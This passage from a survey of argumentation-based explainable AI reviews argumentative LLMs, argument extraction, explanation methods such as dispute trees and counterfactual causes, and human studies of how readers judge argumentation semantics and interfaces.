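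The same researchers then built a version better suited to debates. It writes arguments from each speaker's perspective and scores each argument separately from its link to the argument it supports or attacks. A second model, designed to choose between given answers, sets the claim's starting score.

This version reached 78.4%, but the second model alone reached 77.0%. With a neutral starting score, this version reached 74.8%, about the same as direct answering. Better arguments can therefore close the gap with direct answering, although they add little to a good starting estimate. They helped most when the second model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors but introduced 33.

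The formula did well in this test. When the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash decide in place of the formula, using the same graph, scores and starting score, it was right only 75.1% of the time, which is some evidence for keeping a fixed calculation. *ART* (2026) instead uses a judge model to compare every supporting argument with every attacking one. A reader can recalculate an ArgLLM's answer by hand, but has to trust each of the judge's comparisons.

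### Where the scores come from

The simplest way to get an argument's score is to ask the model for one. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues compared this with three more elaborate methods in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025). Those methods have the model write several versions and measure how far they differ. Asking directly gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 set-ups and was never significantly worse than the best method. The researchers used fairly small models and ran each set-up once.

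Another option is to train a model to give scores that lead to correct answers. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on claims that could be true, false or uncertain. On their 750 test claims, accuracy rose from 58.5% with untrained scores to 67.7% with trained ones. When the model answered directly, accuracy was 63.5% without training and 65.9% with it.

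But the trained scores reflected the quality of the arguments themselves less well. Freedman and colleagues measured how well the scores matched an expected ranking of arguments by quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. The untrained model reached 0.88 and the most accurate trained scorer only 0.71. Further training on rankings and on consistent scoring raised agreement to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on the 750 claims to 58.4%. On a second dataset, the two trained versions were about equally accurate, so the trade-off may not be general. Still, a user who sees 0.9 beside an argument will assume the argument is good, and a trained score doesn't guarantee that.

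Users can dispute both arguments and scores. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web version with a slider for each argument's score and buttons for adding supporters and attackers. Users can also upload documents for the model to draw on. In one example from the original ArgLLM tests, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed the faulty reasoning could change the answer to "true" by lowering the score to 0.5. DF-QuAD guarantees that weakening an attacker never weakens the claim it attacks.

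### Extracting arguments from finished text

Cakar and Kristensson (2025), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, start from text that AI systems have already written. In their main example, several AI agents with different specialities write a risk assessment together. The pipeline then has four steps:

1. A version of GPT-4.1-mini, trained for the task, marks the passages that state a claim or a reason.
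2. A much smaller model, ModernBERT, labels pairs of passages as support, attack or unrelated.
3. A program turns the result into a form of assumption-based argumentation with support, and looks for large sets of arguments that can stand together.
4. The user supplies trusted facts, and the program lists the passages that these facts attack. The agents can then revise their text.

Cakar and Kristensson measured the first two steps with F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. A perfect score is 100 or 1, depending on the scale. On a collection of student essays, GPT-4.1 scored 94.44 for labelling individual words and 86.97 for finding exactly the right passages. The cheaper model in the pipeline did almost as well. For relations between passages, on a collection of short argumentative texts, GPT-4.1 scored 0.81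 and ModernBERT scored 0.79.

These scores are good, but the remaining errors could badly distort a graph. ModernBERT found only 70% of the attacks in the test. When it misses one, that attack is missing from the graph, and the program may accept an argument even though the text contains an objection to it.

It also labelled about 19% of unrelated pairs as support or attack. That matters more in a long document, where nearly all pairs are unrelated. A report with 100 passages has 9,900 ordered pairs. If 100 of them are related, the same error rate would add more than 1,800 false links. Cakar and Kristensson can reduce the problem by comparing only nearby passages, and distant passages may be easier to tell apart. Scores on short texts don't show how well the labelling works in a long report.

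The fact-checking step has only been demonstrated. Cakar and Kristensson chose statements from the risk assessment, wrote facts that contradicted them, and found that the pipeline produced the expected attacks. They call this automatic hallucination detection, but a test on planted contradictions doesn't measure how many real errors the pipeline would miss or how many correct statements it would flag.

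Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* describes a system that checks a language model's reasoning. The system translates the written reasoning, for example about a patient's symptoms, into a defeasible logic program, runs the program and compares the result with the model's own conclusion. A mismatch could mean that the model reasoned badly or that the translation was wrong, so someone has to check both.

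Many pipelines use another language model to check the graph. Bąba and Chudziak planted structural faults, such as arguments that support each other in a circle, in graphs that people had annotated. Gemini 3.7 Flash found at least 93% of each type of fault in all three attempts. But it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it sometimes gave different results for an identical graph. An ordinary program catches all these faults without false alarms in about a millisecond, but it can't detect when a link marked as support should be an attack, because that depends on what the passages mean. Bąba and Chudziak point out that in ArgLLMs, nobody checks the support and attack labels or the starting scores.

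### Exact reasoning from a wrong reading

Koumi and Kakas call their system's reliability "absolute" with respect to the translated policy. As with rAIson, this claim covers only the step from rules to decision. An error in translating the policy or reading a case can still lead to a wrong decision.

ArgEval combines a language model with a fixed calculation, so its results can be wrong when the model misreads a case. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, the language model gpt-oss-20b turned clinical guidelines for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, into argument graphs for nine treatments. The graph for surgery correctly included the reasons not to operate. But when the model processed the description of a patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, it failed to identify those reasons as applicable. Every later step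 was correct, but because of this error the calculation ranked surgery above a suitable drug.

Building the graphs also introduced errors. The researchers tried eight ways of having gpt-oss-20b build graphs from the same guidelines. The results matched the correct recommendations 44% to 85% of the time, compared with 88% when the same model answered directly. All the graphs were readable and every calculation was exact, so neither property is strong evidence that the advice is right.

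### Do the arguments show why the model answered?

The original ArgLLM paper compares its graphs to decision trees, whose rules faithfully explain a decision because they produce it. As with ArgEval, the graphs faithfully explain only the last step, from graph to answer. Freedman and colleagues use the narrower term "procedural faithfulness" for this.

Readers can't tell from a score of 0.85 why the model gave it to an argument. The score may reflect the argument's quality, or the model may have already rated the claim as likely true and scored anything in support of it highly. The agreement of 0.88 between Qwen3-8B's untrained scores and the expected ranking suggests that scores partly reflect quality. A more direct test would replace a good supporting argument with a bad one and check whether the score falls as much for claims the model rates as likely true as for claims it rates as likely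 false.

A more serious problem with extraction is that the graph can be no more faithful to how the model reached its answer than the text is. The ArgEval paper cites research showing that models' written reasoning can leave out factors that affected their answers. Suppose a model recommends penicillin because the doctor's question hinted at that answer, then justifies the choice by citing the guideline. Even a perfect extraction program would produce a graph of the justification that omits the hint.

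Cakar and Kristensson reply that people can't observe each other's neural processes either, and that society manages by judging the reasons people give. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know whether a risk assessment is well supported, but a poor one for an auditor who wants to know what the agents will do in the next case, because that depends on what actually influenced them.

Translation largely avoids the problem. Once a person has approved COGNICA's rules on good grounds, it no longer matters why the language model wrote them, because the rules themselves produce the decision.

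### Can people catch the errors?

Koumi and Kakas rely on human review. The developer compares the translated rules with the policy and is the final judge of whether they match. COGNICA points out dilemmas, and the developer can correct either the rules or the original policy. This has an advantage over checking a language model's answers one at a time, because each correction to a rule applies to every later case.

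Some evidence suggests that review works. The manual review of the 550 policies found 203 translations to change, so careful readers can find many errors. In the ArgEval study, the researchers examined one patient's results, clarified two descriptions and adjusted some scores. After these changes, agreement with the correct recommendations across all 360 patient descriptions rose from 80% to 88%.

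But the ArgEval researchers knew their system well and had the correct answers in front of them. Koumi and Kakas do not report whether a second reviewer would have found the same errors or how many the review missed. Neither study tested whether a ward manager or an office administrator could find the mistakes. Koumi and Kakas report that doctors and patients responded well to a medical assistant built with COGNICA, but those responses, like the ratings of Web-Gorgias-B, don't show whether the rules were right.

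The request-handling policy shows how easy it is to miss an error in turning text into rules. Its first sentence tells people which channel to use. Rule 1 turns this into a reason to accept any request made through that channel, although the policy does not guarantee acceptance. COGNICA would therefore accept every approved helpdesk request from a collaborator, however unreasonable. The error is easy to miss because the rule is short, clear and plausible, and in such a case it creates no dilemma for COGNICA to report.

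The policy's owner can write down some cases and their correct answers before seeing the translation, so that its wording can't influence those answers. An unreasonable request that arrives through the right channel would be a good case to include. Researchers could measure the value of review by planting errors, such as a missing ALWAYS, in translated policies and counting how many the owners find.

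## Computing why a conclusion was accepted or rejected

Correct rules and an exact solver are not enough to explain a decision. A solver returns an extension, which lists every argument that can stand together with the conclusion, including unrelated ones. If the hospital system also held an undisputed argument about visiting hours, the extension would include it alongside the argument for penicillin. Explanation methods identify the arguments that mattered, but they don't all identify the same ones.

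Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, use a case adapted from a Dutch police system that looks for fraudulent web shops. The police normally investigate a shop when someone complains about it. If they investigate and the web address is suspicious, they normally conclude that the shop is fraudulent. They don't investigate if the customer retracts the complaint, unless they know the owner. A suspicious address doesn't count against a shop if the address is registered with the chamber of commerce, unless the registration was recently withdrawn. In this case every one of these conditions holds, which produces eight arguments that conflict:

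| Name | Argument |
|---|---|
| *investigated* | Someone complained, so the police investigate |
| *fraud* | The police investigate and the address is suspicious, so the shop is fraudulent |
| *retracted* | The customer retracted the complaint |
| *no inquiry* | The customer retracted the complaint, so it doesn't lead to an investigation |
| *stands* | The police know the owner, so the retraction doesn't count |
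| *registered* | The address is registered |
| *cleared* | The address is registered, so it doesn't count against the shop |
| *lapsed* | The registration was recently withdrawn, so the address is not registered |

*Retracted* and *stands* attack each other, as do *registered* and *lapsed*. *Stands* also attacks *no inquiry*, which attacks *investigated* and *fraud*. *Lapsed* also attacks *cleared*, which attacks *fraud*. The other four facts (the complaint, the suspicious address, the known owner and the withdrawn registration) are arguments that nothing attacks.

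There are four preferred extensions, one for each way of settling the two mutual attacks. Only the extension that contains both *stands* and *lapsed* also contains *fraud*, so the system accepts *fraud* credulously but not sceptically. That extension has eight members: *fraud*, *stands*, *lapsed*, *investigated* and the four undisputed facts.

### Dispute trees and related admissibility

A dispute tree represents a debate about one argument:

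1. A proponent puts forward the argument at the root.
2. Below each of the proponent's arguments, an opponent places every argument that attacks it.
3. Below each of the opponent's arguments, the proponent places at most one argument that attacks it.

The tree is admissible if the proponent answers every attack and no argument appears on both sides. The proponent's arguments are called the defence set.

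For *fraud*, the opponent starts with *no inquiry* and *cleared*. The proponent answers with *stands* and *lapsed*, the opponent replies with *retracted* and *registered*, and the proponent repeats *stands* and *lapsed*. The tree continues forever without adding new arguments, and the defence set is {*fraud*, *stands*, *lapsed*}.

Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, turn this into a definition of explanation. An argument X defends Y if X is Y itself, if X attacks an attacker of Y, or if a chain of such defences leads from X to Y. A set is related admissible if it is admissible and contains an argument, called a "topic", that every member defends. An explanation of X is a related admissible set with X as its topic. They proved that the defence set of every admissible dispute tree is an explanation, and that every explanation contains such a defence set. *Fraud*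 has only one explanation, {*fraud*, *stands*, *lapsed*}, which leaves out five of the eight members of the extension.

When there are several explanations, a program can choose among them by size:

- A compact explanation contains no smaller explanation.
- A minimal explanation has the fewest arguments of all.
- A verbose explanation is not part of any larger explanation.
- A maximal explanation has the most arguments of all.

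In Fan and Toni's example, someone looking for a room in London chooses a student residence over two hotels. Neither hotel is cheap, the first is not quiet, and the second (the Ritz) is fully booked. "Neither hotel is cheap" is a minimal explanation. "The first is not quiet and the Ritz is full" is compact but not minimal, because it uses two reasons instead of one. The verbose explanation includes all three reasons.

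### Why fraudulent, and why not honest?

Borg and Bex start from an extension E and define two sets. Defending(A, E) contains the arguments in E that directly or indirectly defend A. NoDefAgainst(A, E) contains the arguments that directly or indirectly attack A and against which E provides no defence. The explanations then depend on the kind of acceptance:

| Question | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Why does the system accept A credulously? | Defending(A, E) for one extension E that contains A |
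| Why does it accept A sceptically? | Defending(A, E) for all extensions, combined |
| Why does it not accept A sceptically? | NoDefAgainst(A, E) for all extensions without A, combined |
| Why does it not accept A even credulously? | NoDefAgainst(A, E) for all extensions, combined |

The system can judge the shop fraudulent because of the arguments {*stands*, *lapsed*}, but it cannot be certain because of {*retracted*, *no inquiry*, *registered*, *cleared*}. A program can also list the premises of these arguments. The shop may be fraudulent because the police know the owner and the registration was withdrawn, but it may not be fraudulent, because the customer retracted the complaint and the address is registered.

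The first answer omits the complaint and the suspicious address, which are the grounds for suspecting fraud, because they are premises of *fraud* itself and this method lists only the arguments that defend it. An owner who read the answer might reasonably think the police treat being known to them as evidence of fraud. Fan and Toni's explanations include the topic, *fraud*, so their premises include the complaint and the address.

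The sceptical explanation can mislead in a different way, because it combines arguments from different extensions. In the damp ceiling example, the combined explanation for calling a plumber includes both the argument that blames the kitchen pipe and the one that blames the bathroom pipe, although they attack each other. A program should show the two arguments as alternatives.

A contrastive explanation answers "Why A rather than B?" Borg and Bex compute it by taking the arguments that the explanation for accepting A shares with the explanation for not accepting B. If they share none, the program returns both explanations. For *fraud* rather than *no inquiry*, the answer is *stands* (the police know the owner). For *fraud* rather than *cleared*, it is *lapsed* (the registration was withdrawn). If the user names no alternative, Borg and Bex suggest using all the arguments that directly attack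 the conclusion. Here that gives {*stands*, *lapsed*} again, so it doesn't shorten the explanation.

The owner would naturally ask why the police consider the shop fraudulent and not honest. The system can't answer directly, because no argument concludes that the shop is honest, and failing to establish fraud doesn't establish honesty. The author could add a rule that shops are normally honest, which would produce the argument *honest*. *Honest* and *fraud* would attack each other, and the contrastive explanation would be {*fraud*, *stands*, *lapsed*}. This explanation is much better because it includes *fraud*, which defends itself against *honest*, and so its premises include the complaint and the suspicious address.

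### Which fact would reverse the result?

A simple way to find out is to delete each fact in turn and rerun the solver. The answer depends on whether the rules have priorities. Borg and Bex use none, although the word "unless" in the policy suggests that *stands* should override *retracted* and that *lapsed* should override *registered*. Adding these priorities leaves only one extension, which contains *fraud*.

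| Fact deleted | Preferred extensions with *fraud*, no priorities | Result with priorities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 4 | Fraudulent |
| The police know the owner | 0 of 2 | Not fraudulent |
| The registration was withdrawn | 0 of 2 | Not fraudulent |
| The customer retracted the complaint | 1 of 2 | Fraudulent |
| The address is registered | 1 of 2 | Fraudulent |
| Both the retraction and the registration | 1 of 1 | Fraudulent |
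| Someone complained | No argument for fraud | Not fraudulent |
| The address is suspicious | No argument for fraud | Not fraudulent |

With priorities, deleting any one of four facts reverses the result. A method that uses only arguments and attacks finds just two of them, the known owner and the withdrawn registration. It treats the complaint and the address as irrelevant because they attack nothing. The program has to examine the arguments' internal structure to find all four.

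### Necessary, sufficient and actual causes

*Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) distinguishes arguments that are sufficient for a conclusion from those that are necessary for it. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) restates the definitions, calling one argument relevant to another if a chain of attacks leads from the first to the second.

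- A set S is sufficient for A if all its members are relevant to A, S is conflict-free, and S defends both A and its own members.
- An argument B is necessary for A if it is relevant to A and every admissible set that contains A also contains B.

In the shop with priorities, {*stands*, *lapsed*} is sufficient and both its members are necessary. The "but for" test from law gives the same answer. It checks whether the system would still accept the conclusion if it rejected a given argument.

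Either of two small additions makes the methods give different results. In the first, the shop paid the customer to retract the complaint. This argument, *paid*, is a second reason why the retraction doesn't count. In the second, which replaces the first, a standing order requires the police to investigate even after a retraction. This argument, *order*, attacks *no inquiry*. *Stands* attacks *order*, because the order applies only when a retraction counts.

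| Method | Shop with priorities | With *paid* | With *order* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact explanations | {*fraud*, *stands*, *lapsed*} | {*fraud*, *stands*, *lapsed*} and {*fraud*, *paid*, *lapsed*} | {*fraud*, *stands*, *lapsed*} |
| Necessary arguments | *stands*, *lapsed* | *lapsed* | *stands*, *lapsed* |
| But-for causes | *stands*, *lapsed* | *lapsed* | *lapsed* |
| Actual causes | *stands*; *lapsed* | *lapsed*; *stands* and *paid* together | *stands*; *lapsed* |

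The last three rows leave out *fraud* itself and the rejected arguments.

With *paid*, neither reason for ignoring the retraction is necessary, because the other would be enough. The but-for test therefore gives no reason why the retraction failed. With *order*, the test leaves out *stands*, although *stands* is what defeats *no inquiry*. If the system rejected *stands*, the standing order would take effect and the shop would still count as fraudulent.

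Liu and colleagues handle both cases with a definition of actual cause that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. In their version, a set of arguments with their labels is a cause of a conclusion if it meets three conditions:

1. The arguments have those labels, and the system accepts the conclusion.
2. Changing at least one of the labels makes the system no longer accept the conclusion, possibly while some other arguments keep their actual labels.
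3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The second condition improves on the but-for test in two ways. It allows several arguments to change at once, so the test can identify *stands* and *paid* as jointly a cause. It also allows arguments to be held fixed. With *order* held at its actual label, out, rejecting *stands* lets *no inquiry* succeed, and *fraud* fails. To change an argument's label, the program edits the graph, adding an attacker to force the argument out or removing its attackers to force it in.

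The *order* case shows that "necessary" can mislead. *Stands* is necessary in Borg and Bex's sense, because every admissible set with *fraud* contains it. But if the owner proves that the police have mistaken him for someone else, *stands* disappears from the graph and the result doesn't change. An explanation for someone who wants to challenge a decision should show what would happen without the fact, and the but-for test does this better than either of the others.

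Liu and colleagues' method also has a problem with frameworks that allow several labellings. It counts an argument as a cause if, after the change, at least one labelling doesn't accept the conclusion. In the shop without priorities, some labellings reject *fraud* before anything changes, so even an irrelevant argument about the weather would count as a cause. This contradicts their proposition that every cause is relevant to the conclusion. A stricter version, which they leave for future work, requires that no labelling accept the conclusion after the change. It would exclude the weather argument and still identify *stands* and *lapsed* as causes.

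### Explaining a change in numerical strength

People using a weighted bipolar framework often want to know why one option has overtaken another. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2024) compares the framework before and after an update to find the changes responsible. Its example is about buying or selling a commodity, but the same numbers work for the shop. To keep the arithmetic simple, an argument's strength is its starting score plus the strengths of its supporters minus those of its attackers.

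At first, the case for fraud starts at 1 and the case for clearing the shop starts at 5. The suspicious address, with a strength of 1, supports the first and attacks the second, so clearing the shop leads by 4 to 2. Then three things change:

- The starting score of the address argument rises to 2.
- A new argument, that the registration has lapsed, attacks the case for clearing the shop. It starts at 3.
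- Another new argument, that the shop recently moved to a new address, attacks the address argument and supports the one about the lapsed registration. It starts at 1.

The case for fraud now leads by 2 to 0. To explain this, the program undoes some of the changes and recalculates.

| Changes kept | Fraud | Clearing the shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Address | 3 | 3 |
| Lapsed registration | 2 | 1 |
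| Move | 1 | 5 |
| Address, move | 2 | 4 |
| Lapsed registration, move | 1 | 1 |
| Address, lapsed registration | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |

A set of changes is a sufficient explanation if those changes alone alter the ranking. Here the smallest such sets are the address alone and the lapsed registration alone. A sufficient set is also a counterfactual explanation if undoing its changes, while keeping the others, restores the original ranking. The smallest counterfactual explanation here is the lapsed registration. A sufficient set is a necessary explanation if it shares a member with every other sufficient set and no smaller sufficient set does the same. Here it consists of the address and the lapsed registration, so at least one of the two had to change.

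In the first result, the change to the address alone only produces a tie, which counts because the definition covers any change in the ranking. Telling the owner that this change was enough to put the case for fraud ahead would be wrong. Kampik and colleagues provide a working program but no test in a real application, because they think such applications are still too new.

### From a Gorgias trace to sentences

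Gorgias returns a trace of rule labels that few users could read, so Spanoudakis and colleagues turn it into sentences. As in the salary example, ordinary rules supply the reasons for a decision (the attributive part), and priority rules supply the reasons for preferring it (the contrastive part). Assumptions supply what the user should check (the actionable part).

The social media assistant's reasons for hiding the manager's political post contain all three parts. The post also covers a topic that interests the user. The trace has seven labels.

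| Labels in the trace | Part | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| `r3` | Attributive | The assistant hid the post because it is new, political and negative |
| `c4`, `pr7` | Contrastive | This reason is stronger than the one for giving the post default priority |
| `c5`, `c6`, `pr8` | Contrastive | It is also stronger than the reasons for marking the post as important, namely the user's interests and, if the post is negative, the manager |
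| `ass(negative(p2))` | Actionable | Someone needs to confirm that the post is negative |

To produce the contrastive sentences, the program first drops any priority that a higher one already covers. It then works down from each remaining priority to the option that lost, collects the facts on both sides, and fills in a fixed template.

The output doesn't keep the parts strictly separate. Rule `r3` allows the assistant to hide any new post. "Political" and "negative" are conditions of the priority rules, but the program puts them in the attributive sentence. This helps the reader, since "because it is new" would explain very little. A developer who wants to change the policy still needs the labels to find the right rule. The actionable sentence also omits what the assistant should do if the assumption is wrong.

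The same approach would give the shop's owner a clearer answer than a list of defending arguments. The shop counts as fraudulent because someone complained and its address is suspicious. These reasons outweigh the retraction because the police know the owner, and they outweigh the registration, which was recently withdrawn.

Developers can replace the templates with their own text. Medica, a system that decides who may see a patient's medical records, attaches an explanation in ordinary language and the relevant article of law to each rule. If a requester wants more access than Medica grants, Medica runs a second version of the policy in which the purpose of the request or circumstances such as the patient's consent can be assumed, and reports which of these would have to be true to allow that access. GAID, the gynaecology assistant, uses the actionable part to suggest what a doctor should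 look into, such as whether the patient has had the HPV vaccine.

### Short explanations and complete ones

Complete explanations can quickly become too long to read. Suppose a conclusion faces four objections, and each has three independent replies. A compact explanation needs only four replies, one for each objection, but there are 81 ways to choose them. The verbose explanation includes all twelve replies.

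Some methods produce even shorter explanations. The abstract of *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* reports that necessary and sufficient explanations can be strictly smaller than minimal ones. In the shop example with *paid*, *lapsed* is the only necessary defender, while every compact explanation has two defenders. *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* goes further and omits some replies that admissibility requires. In its example, people debate whether to hold a conference in person. Concerns about climate change and an objection to those concerns both count against meeting in person. The case for a virtual conference therefore succeeds whichever of the two is accepted, so the explanation doesn't have to settle the climate dispute.

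The choice of semantics also affects the length of an explanation. Borg and Bex (2020) proved in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* that the explanation for an argument in the grounded extension is always contained in its explanations under the complete, preferred and stable semantics.

Leaving out defending arguments can make a sound decision look careless. If the hospital system's explanation includes only the guideline's recommendation of penicillin, a pharmacist who sees the allergy in the patient's record will think the system missed it. The clinic's test answers that objection and is also the fact most worth checking.

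Leaving out alternative defences can waste people's effort. In the shop with *paid*, an explanation that mentions only the known owner and the lapsed registration is correct and compact, but the owner might spend weeks proving that the police have confused him with someone else, only to learn that the payment to the customer leads to the same result. Similarly, if the traveller in London hears only that the hotels are expensive, he or she might ask the Ritz for a discount, although it has no rooms.

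A reasonable compromise is to show one compact explanation, mark the facts whose removal would reverse the decision, and say how many other replies the system has to each objection. The owner would then see that proving the registration is still valid would help, but disputing his identity alone would not.

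## Explanation interfaces and what people understand from them

Once a program has selected the arguments that explain a decision, its interface has to display them. For example, if the hospital system recommends penicillin after the family doctor has withdrawn her report, the interface could show the pharmacist the reasons in any of four formats.

| Format | What the pharmacist sees | Strength | Weakness |
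|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "The guideline recommends penicillin for this infection. The record lists an allergy, but the clinic tested this patient and found none." | She can read it at once | Several conflicts in one paragraph are hard to follow |
| Graph | Three boxes, with an arrow from the clinic's test to the allergy entry and another from the entry to the guideline | She can see which argument answers which | She has to learn what the arrows mean |
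| Table | A row for each drug, with reasons for it, objections and replies | She can compare options | Longer chains of replies don't fit |
| Dialogue | The advice, then an answer to each question she asks, such as "What about the allergy?" | She can pursue her own doubts | It leaves out problems she doesn't think to ask about |

The designer also has to choose what appears first. The opening screen should show the advice, the main reason for it, the answer to any objection the reader is likely to raise, and whether the system has rejected the alternatives or left them undecided. Priorities, sources and further replies can wait until the reader asks for them, as long as the screen shows how many there are. Both sides of a dilemma should appear at the start, because a reader who sees only one may never open the other. If a language model extracted the facts from a patient's file, those facts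 also belong on the first screen, next to the passages they came from.

There is little evidence on which format works best. *Text vs graphs in argument analysis* (2021) had twenty people analyse political debates with text and graph editors and found trade-offs between the two. Clinicians in an older study by Grando and colleagues sometimes preferred text to graphics, and fewer explanations to more.

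### Four outcomes that studies mix up

An explanation can succeed in at least four ways:

- Liking: the pharmacist finds the explanation clear and plausible.
- Trust: she believes the advice and follows it.
- Prediction: she can work out what the system would recommend for another patient, such as one whose allergy nobody has tested.
- Catching errors: she notices when the advice is wrong and can find the statement responsible.

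A clear paragraph supporting bad advice can make people like and trust a system more while making the error harder to catch. Someone can also distrust a system because she can predict it well, for example when she knows that it always accepts what the clinic says.

Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, distinguish arguments from explanations. Nibbled cheese in the kitchen is an argument that there is a mouse, and the mouse explains why the cheese is nibbled. The mouse is not an argument that the cheese was nibbled, because anyone can see that it was. A pharmacist who already accepts the system's advice will read the text on her screen as an explanation of it. To check the advice, she has to treat it as uncertain and read the same text as an argument, asking whether the reasons are good enough.

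### Do people judge arguments as the semantics do?

If readers draw different conclusions from the arguments than the solver does, even a faithful explanation will confuse them. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested the pattern in the penicillin chain, where one argument attacks a second and the second attacks a third. One of their examples was about a car:

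- The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- Someone changed the battery today, so it is working.
- The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

Twenty people in Dubai rated their confidence in the first conclusion from 1 to 7. Their average rating over six such examples was 5.9 for the first argument alone, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the reply. Confidence moved in the predicted direction but did not fully recover, whereas Dung's semantics accept the first argument just as fully after the reply as before the attack.

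A second experiment, with 47 people, included the damp ceiling pattern, in which two arguments contradict each other but both defeat the same objection. Confidence recovered about as well as it did after a single reply. This result fits the preferred semantics but not the grounded semantics.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, recruited 390 volunteers for three online versions of the first experiment. In the version closest to the original, confidence was 5.61 at the start and 5.21 after the reply. When people saw all three arguments at once, the rating was 5.12, which is some evidence against the explanation that they had held back their own objections until the experimenter raised one. Telling people the general rules in advance ("a car will halt if its battery is not working") raised confidence throughout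 but did not remove the drop.

Alternatively, the participants may have had a different graph in mind. "The battery is working" and "the battery is not working" contradict each other, so a reader may think that each attacks the other. In pilot studies reported in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018), only 17% of students and 44% of experts in formal argumentation read Rahwan and colleagues' one-way attacks as one-way. If the attacks were mutual, the first argument would no longer be sceptically accepted under the preferred semantics, and lower confidence would be the right response. An interface should therefore put the direction of an attack into words, for instance "the clinic's test shows that the entry is wrong", rather than just place two conflicting statements side by side.

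Rahwan and colleagues suggest that a program that argues with people may do better not to raise an objection, even one it can answer. That may be good advice when the goal is to persuade, but the pharmacist needs to see the allergy entry even if it lowers her confidence, and a little remaining doubt about the clinic's test is reasonable.

For their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume chose arguments whose attacks people had mostly read as intended. They tested 130 students, who first judged each argument on their own, then discussed it in a small group and gave a final answer. Sixty saw the damp ceiling pattern. The table shows how often their final answers matched each semantics on the two arguments where the semantics differ.

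| Subject of the arguments | Preferred and CF2 | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| A calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

The news reports included a claim that Donald Trump had shot a lion, which some students probably rejected as absurd regardless of the other arguments. Another 25 students saw a pattern in which three arguments attack one another in a cycle and all attack a fourth. CF2, which treats odd and even cycles alike, matched 56% of the relevant answers. The grounded and preferred semantics matched 12%, and the remaining 32% matched none of these semantics.

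These graphs had at most five arguments. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) tested 61 students on twelve frameworks with up to eight arguments. The students imagined looking for treasure on an island where the inhabitants accuse one another of lying, so that general knowledge couldn't help them. They saw both the text and a graph, and again discussed their answers in groups.

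| Semantics | Agreement with students' final answers |
|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% |
| Grounded | 75.0% |
| Preferred | 68.4% |
| Stage2 | 68.4% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% |
| Stage | 62.8% |

Guessing would give 33% agreement. The figure for the grounded semantics looks better than it is, because that semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. Someone who ticked "undecided" every time would agree with it on 80%, more than the students did. Cramer and Guillaume found that many students did something close to this, choosing "undecided" whenever there was any reason for doubt. Among the 27 students who were mostly consistent but did not follow this strategy, agreement was 79.8% with CF2, 73.7% with preferred and 73.1% with grounded.

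Switching a system to CF2 on this evidence would be a mistake, because CF2 can break the guarantee in ASPIC+ that accepted conclusions include everything that strictly follows from them. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues also point out that people reason badly about probabilities, and that nobody takes this as a reason to change probability theory. The experiments are more useful for showing where readers need help. If the system leaves penicillin undecided because the clinic and the family doctor contradict each other, the screen should display that reason in words, since many readers will otherwise expect an answer or assume that "undecided" means "probably not".

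Readers also bring knowledge that isn't in the graph. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren presented formal arguments in plain English and found that people agreed with the formal result in most cases. The significant exceptions seemed to come from what people already knew about the subject.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) had participants read dialogues in five stages and say at each stage how much they agreed with the statements, why, and how the statements were related. Participants often saw relations other than those the researchers had intended. Some were sure that two statements were connected but not whether one supported or attacked the other. They also used degrees of agreement that three labels can't express, and saw support where Dung's framework has only attacks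 and defence. New, correct information did not always change their minds. Polberg and Hunter call their results indicative because the study was exploratory, but the findings suggest that designers can't assume readers will infer the intended links from the text alone.

An interface can express a degree of confidence in a conclusion by showing how many extensions contain it. In *Enumerating Preferred Extensions*, Toniolo, Norman and Oren tested whether people link believability to such counts and found that they tend to agree with a semantics based on this idea. This is a reason to display the counts, but users may mistake them for probabilities. In the web shop example without priorities, one of the four preferred extensions contains the argument for fraud. An owner who reads "1 of 4" may take it for a 25% chance of fraud, although nobody has estimated a probability.

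### What a graph changes

*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) tested the common claim that graphs make arguments easier to understand. The participants were 98 master's students in Belgrade with no background in computer science or argumentation. After a tutorial, 57 saw short texts with graphs and 41 saw only the texts. In 16 tasks, both groups rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 4. Vesic and colleagues then checked how often the ratings followed principles proposed for numerical argument strength.

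| Principle | What it requires | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Adding an unconnected argument doesn't change the ranking of the others | 73.1% | 88.8% |
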